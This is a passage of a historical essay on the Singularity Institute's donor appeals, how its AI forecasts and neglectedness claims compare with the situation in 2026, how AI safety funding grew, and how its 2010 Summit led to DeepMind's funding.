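One possible explanation is that the staff had come to expect AI later, or had become less sure when to expect it. The Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter is some evidence of growing doubt. In it, the institute concluded from Armstrong's study that people should widen their estimates, and wrote that nobody could confidently call AI near or far. But it had said much the same in 2010, months before it printed Tallinn's "only one shot".

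There is also no sign that the Institute had moved its expected date back. That January, Danaylov (2012) published *Luke Muehlhauser*, an interview with the new director, under the headline "Superhuman AI is Coming This Century". The wording may be the interviewer's, but the date it implies is no later than the one in Tallinn's phrase of 2010. The December newsletter carried the winter appeal, and elsewhere in it the Institute wrote that the danger might come "at some point over the next hundred years". The Institute had a rough timeline and was willing to share it with donors, but no longer included it in the request for money. Changed beliefs help explain why it stopped giving years such as 2008 or 2010, but that had happened long before.

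Outside criticism is a more plausible cause, although Karnofsky's assessment of May 2012 came too late to have started the change. The strategic plan that supplied the summer checklist dates from August 2011, Muehlhauser became director that November, and Singularity University first approached the Institute about the Summit in late 2011. In his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded around the same time, Muehlhauser answered a question about the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". His own largest concern when he first got involved had been a shortage of academic publications, and he had written about how to fix it in March 2011, before he became an intern.

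Karnofsky may still have hastened the move away from dates. One supporter doubled his usual donation in the summer drive, partly because he liked how the staff had responded to the criticism. But Karnofsky had hardly complained about dates, so leaving them out did not address his objections. Academics' opinions probably influenced the wording more. Researchers had told the Institute that a partisan name would embarrass them. In the spring of 2013, Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that mathematics gained academic attention much faster than "technological forecasting research". The Institute was trying to recruit mathematicians, so it had a good reason to talk less about AI timelines.

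The audience for the appeals had also changed. LessWrong opened in February 2009, and by December 2010 its readers were apparently supplying most of the early money in a drive. Yudkowsky wrote in the winter thread that he had spent years trying other ways to support the Institute before the site started working. Muehlhauser added that people who came through an interest in rationality were on average more useful than those who came through an interest in the Singularity. The second group's conclusions about AI risk often seemed to him "damn-near random", even after argument, although he named Thiel and several others as exceptions.

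These newer supporters wanted to compare charities, and they asked what each item on a list would cost and where the next dollar should go. A checklist was more useful for answering such questions than a predicted date for AI. Paul Crowley, who had pressed Karnofsky on extinction risk in 2010, wrote under Fox's post that the organizations most like the Institute outside its own field were GiveWell and similar groups.

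The timing is not perfect, since the Institute addressed its 2010 appeal to people interested in "optimal philanthropy" but still used some of its most dramatic language. The old audience also remained. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the 2012 Summit, describes "several hundred futurists" hearing that people would live forever. But after the sale, the Institute no longer needed them to fill a conference hall. Singularity University did not keep the Summit's old character, some of which passed to EA Global, a conference for effective altruists. Amy Willey Labenz, who had run the last three Summits, organized EA Global in some years.

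## Whether the forecasts and the promised value of early gifts held up

The Institute told donors that powerful AI was coming, that almost nobody was preparing for it and that early gifts would be unusually effective. As of December 2026 the forecast looks right, though the Institute worded it so loosely that it could hardly have been wrong. The claim that almost nobody was preparing was close to the truth. The value of the early gifts is much harder to judge, partly because the Institute's conference helped start a company that may have made AI arrive sooner.

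### The forecasts in late 2026

In 2007 the Institute wrote that humanity would likely create powerful AI "in the coming decades". Nineteen years later, AI is speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Software that can do this is powerful by any ordinary standard, so the forecast has come true.

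The forecast of "the coming decades" was also easy to get right, since it would have counted as a success if the same software had arrived in 2045. If smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2028, someone who in 2010 spread their belief evenly over the remaining 90 years of the century will have given that year a 1.1 percent chance. Someone who spread half their belief evenly over 2025 to 2034 will have given it 5 percent, and will deserve about 4.5 times as much credit. Nobody can score "the coming decades" this way, because the phrase assigns no probability to any year.

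| Made | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Arguable |
| 2000 | The Institute: its own AI surpasses people, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2006 | Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Three years left |
| 2007 | Voss: AI almost certainly by 2017 | Wrong |
| 2007 | The Institute: powerful AI in the coming decades | Right, but too vague to fail |
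| 2010 | Tallinn: machines take humanity's crown this century | 74 years left |

Whether Vinge's forecast held up is arguable, because he predicted when people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, not when they would create it. If successors to the language models of 2023 become superhuman, he was about right.

Kurzweil's date was a much riskier prediction, and he still stood by it in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. Some forecasters now expect an earlier date. Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even that might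 not satisfy Kurzweil's wording, because an AI that can do everything a human being can would also have to do physical work, such as fixing a sink.

He has kept 2045 as the date of his forecast but lowered the increase in human intelligence he expects by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase, while the Hungarian article gives a figure of up to a millionfold. At his own rate of one doubling a year, that thousandfold difference is about ten years' progress.

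A larger panel is far more cautious, with a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarizes the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. But the panel was estimating when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after AGI arrives.

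The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate. In August even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The dates forecast in the spring are therefore probably too late.

Unlike the Institute's forecast, the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), included numbers that anyone could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on those measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75 percent.

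Lee makes the opposite complaint about the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will grade it, since the report doesn't define AGI. The Institute's 2007 forecast had the same fault.

The Institute deserves more credit for advising in 2010 that plans should allow for AI in the medium term. A recent survey of technology experts had given a median date of 2085. People who followed the Institute's advice would have started preparing early enough to have something ready by now, whether or not they thought early AI was likely.

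### A route the Institute had not planned for

In 2000 the Institute planned to design a program that understood and rewrote its own code. Today's AI came from deep learning. Engineers build a network of many layers of simple units, and a computer adjusts the connections between them using an enormous number of examples until the network's answers improve. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand or fully understands it.

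Millicosm's *Book Review*, about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the AI company DeepMind, dates the turning point to 2012, when a University of Toronto laboratory used graphics chips to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network. DeepMind researchers later used a family of language models to show that larger models trained on more data performed better.

The Institute underestimated hardware. In 2010 it called AI primarily a software problem that Moore's law would not solve. New ideas mattered, but many worked only because computing had become so cheap. Kurzweil was right to watch the price of computing. But he expected the software to come from detailed models of the brain's regions, so even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as he predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how it would be developed.

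The Institute's warnings held up better than its designs. In 2004 it argued that cheaper computing would mostly help people who build AI by trial and error, and Yudkowsky feared that they would succeed before anyone had a theory of how to make it safe. Deep learning is trial and error on a huge scale. METR's estimate also supports the mild form of the intelligence explosion, in which AI helps people make better AI, but it can't show whether that process will keep accelerating on its own.

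### How neglected the problem was

The Institute's claim that AI safety was neglected has held up best. The Institute spent about $645,000 in 2010. In 2026 the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, listed eleven funders whose gifts for 2025 add up to about $550 million, with about $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $645,000 | The Institute's own spending |
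| 2017 | $9 million | Estimated spending on AI safety by everyone |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Gifts from the main funders |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Expected gifts from the main funders |

The figure for 2017 is an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism, as repeated in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The later rows are based on many guesses. They count some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and leave out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

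The total for 2025 is about 860 times what the Institute spent in 2010, or nearly 600 times after inflation. This comparison makes the Institute's claim look slightly stronger than it should, because the Future of Humanity Institute and a few others were also at work in 2010. But even if they had spent ten times as much as the Institute, funding would have grown almost eightyfold before inflation.

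*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field's research directions, gives a similar picture. Its chart of events is almost empty until 2012 and 2013, then rises steeply from 2015 to 2017. The author warns that the heights reflect the number of events in the database, not the amount of work done, so the chart is better evidence of when the growth began than of how large it was.

Early gifts paid for very little of the safety work done since. At their 2025 rate, the main funders give away the equivalent of the Institute's whole 2010 budget in about ten hours. Funding may grow much further. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential new giving to all causes, and models how much of it might reach AI safety. If a dollar given in 2007 was worth much more than one given today, the most likely reason is that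 it helped bring in the people and money that followed.

### The donors who came later

The best evidence for this comes from a critic, Karnofsky, who went on to lead Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The organization grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It supplied about $400 million of the 2025 total, or nearly three-quarters.

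In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. In its published explanation of the grant, it wrote that its staff's informal conversations with MIRI over several years had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, and eventually to make AI risk one of its main causes. Open Philanthropy had little reason to flatter MIRI, since it criticized MIRI's research at length in the same document.

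Even if only 1 percent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for AI safety exist because of the Institute, that is $4 million, or about six years of the Institute's spending at the 2010 rate. But Karnofsky might have taken up the cause anyway once deep learning started to produce striking results, in which case the Institute only made him start earlier.

Tallinn is a clearer case. He has said Yudkowsky's essays first drew him to the subject, and he helped fund the Institute's 2010 matching drive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, gave away about $34 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Institute spent about $2.9 million in total from 2010 through 2012. If there was even a one in ten chance that he would never have taken up AI risk without the Institute, its expected contribution to the 2025 AI grants alone is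 also about $2.9 million.

The fuller text of the *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from OpenAI's foundation, the large donors have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's recent fame has not yet brought in much money from new donors. This makes the early recruits more important, and it suggests that fame attracts donors less effectively than whatever persuaded those recruits.

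The Singularity Institute's link to the Future of Life Institute is weaker. The physicist Max Tegmark spoke at the 2011 Summit, and in 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others to reduce the risks from powerful technologies. A year later Elon Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research. Tegmark's talk doesn't show that the Summit changed his mind, so most of the credit due to the Singularity Institute would have to come through Tallinn.

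Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. In the acknowledgments, he thanks Muehlhauser and Shulman for especially detailed comments, and Yudkowsky and Salamon, among many others, for discussions. The Institute's people evidently improved the book. But Bostrom would probably have written some version of it without them, and it was taken seriously because of the academic reputation he had spent well over a decade building.

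### What became of the research

Open Philanthropy was much less impressed by the research. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months for it to assess. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

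The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, though the five results reviewed were only a sample of its work, weighted toward work by its newer staff.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. It may have been right. If so, a dozen specialists could not tell good work from bad, and an ordinary donor had no chance of doing so.

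The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if world-changing AI came through deep learning within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, and most of the forecasts above now place the arrival of such AI before then. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum because it was unsure of its judgment and wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in explaining why an AI's goals might go wrong. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, after an outside expert praised one of the results.

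In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought work on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders now argue for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The Institute had told its early donors that it would build a Friendly AI, but neither it nor anyone else has built one.

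In 2012 the Institute told donors that it had done enough movement-building to turn to research, which it presented as more valuable. The movement-building has proved the more valuable of the two, however, since it brought in Tallinn and helped to interest Karnofsky, while the research has had much less visible effect.

The movement-building also had drawbacks. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of talking about the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it, and had discouraged some from working on it for fear of the association. Sinick had made much the same complaint in 2010. Nobody has counted the researchers who stayed away, so the net effect on the number working on the problem can't be calculated.

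### DeepMind and its rivals

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind, which they hoped would build general AI. They went to that summer's Summit in San Francisco. According to Millicosm's summary of Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

Hassabis began by talking about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him back the next day to hear about the company. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis and Thiel met at the conference and that Thiel invested $2 million. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reported that the chess conversation took place at a party at Thiel's house and that Thiel invested about $2.25 million.

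Mallaby thinks Hassabis had no other options, because nobody else was "crazy enough to invest in an AI startup" whose first product was more than a decade away. If so, DeepMind might not have existed without the Summit. But Hassabis told the Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so he might well have found another way to reach Thiel.

Tallinn played a smaller part in funding DeepMind than some accounts suggest. A commenter who was evidently Tallinn corrected the LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, writing that his fund had joined only the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

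DeepMind led to other companies. Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both. Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow. Musk then decided he wanted to work on AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind and failed, and Google bought it in early 2014 for about $650 million. The next year Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI as a rival. Several OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on the MIRI grant.

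People who gave to the Institute to make AI safe may therefore have helped pay for the introduction that set off a race to build it. How much this sped up AI development is uncertain. AlexNet came from Toronto, and Google's translation researchers designed the transformer, so deep learning would surely have advanced without DeepMind. Money may also have been less scarce than it looked. *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's history, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough as independent AI companies, though with difficulty.

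The Institute's circle arguably also improved the race. Mallaby observes that every early AI company began with people saying that they mustn't destroy humanity. Without the Institute, the first companies might have had founders who never worried about it. But the founders' worries did not stop them from competing. At an event that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted, Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies. He also said that people would come to see the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

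### What a dollar given in 2007 achieved

Estimating the return on early gifts from later AI safety funding requires knowing how much of that funding the Institute caused. The main funders gave about $550 million for AI safety in 2025. If the Institute caused 10 percent of that, its $2.9 million of spending from 2010 to 2012 brought in $55 million in that year alone, or about $19 for each dollar spent. If it caused 0.01 percent, the return was about two cents per dollar. No record can settle which figure is closer, because the answer depends on what Karnofsky, Tallinn and others would have done without the Institute.

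The calculation also counts only money, so a million dollars for research that turns out to be useless adds as much to the total as a million for research that prevents a disaster.

People choose which effects to trace after they know what mattered. The 2010 Summit is famous because DeepMind succeeded, but hundreds of other introductions at the Summits produced nothing. Thiel promoted eight unusual charities to his guests that December, and a fair judgment of his strategy would cover all eight. According to Lee, Benaich applies a stricter rule to the *State of AI Report*'s own forecasts, grading a prediction with several conditions on all of them and not on the easiest. By that standard, the Institute's account would have to include the theory it called nearly complete in 2004 and the papers that donors funded but authors never finished.

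The largest difficulty is that people disagree about whether some of the effects were good. Suppose the safety work that grew out of early gifts lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and each year of lost preparation raised it by one. The gifts would still have reduced the risk if the Institute's network brought powerful AI forward by one year, but would have increased it if the network brought AI forward by three. These inputs are guesses, and a modest change to any of them can determine whether the gifts helped or did harm.

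People disagree even about whether losing those years was bad. DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which may help scientists design medicines, won a Nobel Prize, and slower AI progress would have delayed such benefits. Thiel worried in 2009 that the Singularity might take too long, and he has since turned against the cause he once funded. In a lecture in September 2025, he described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. He would presumably see DeepMind as the benefit of the Institute's early years and the AI safety movement as the harm, while Yudkowsky would see the reverse.

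The value of a single gift is also hard to judge, because these effects came from the Institute as a whole. The Institute's 2007 surplus apparently carried it through a deficit in 2008. If it would otherwise have closed, the 2007 donors share credit for everything that followed, including the Summit where Hassabis found his investor. If it would have cut a salary and continued, their gifts paid for a few months of one person's work.
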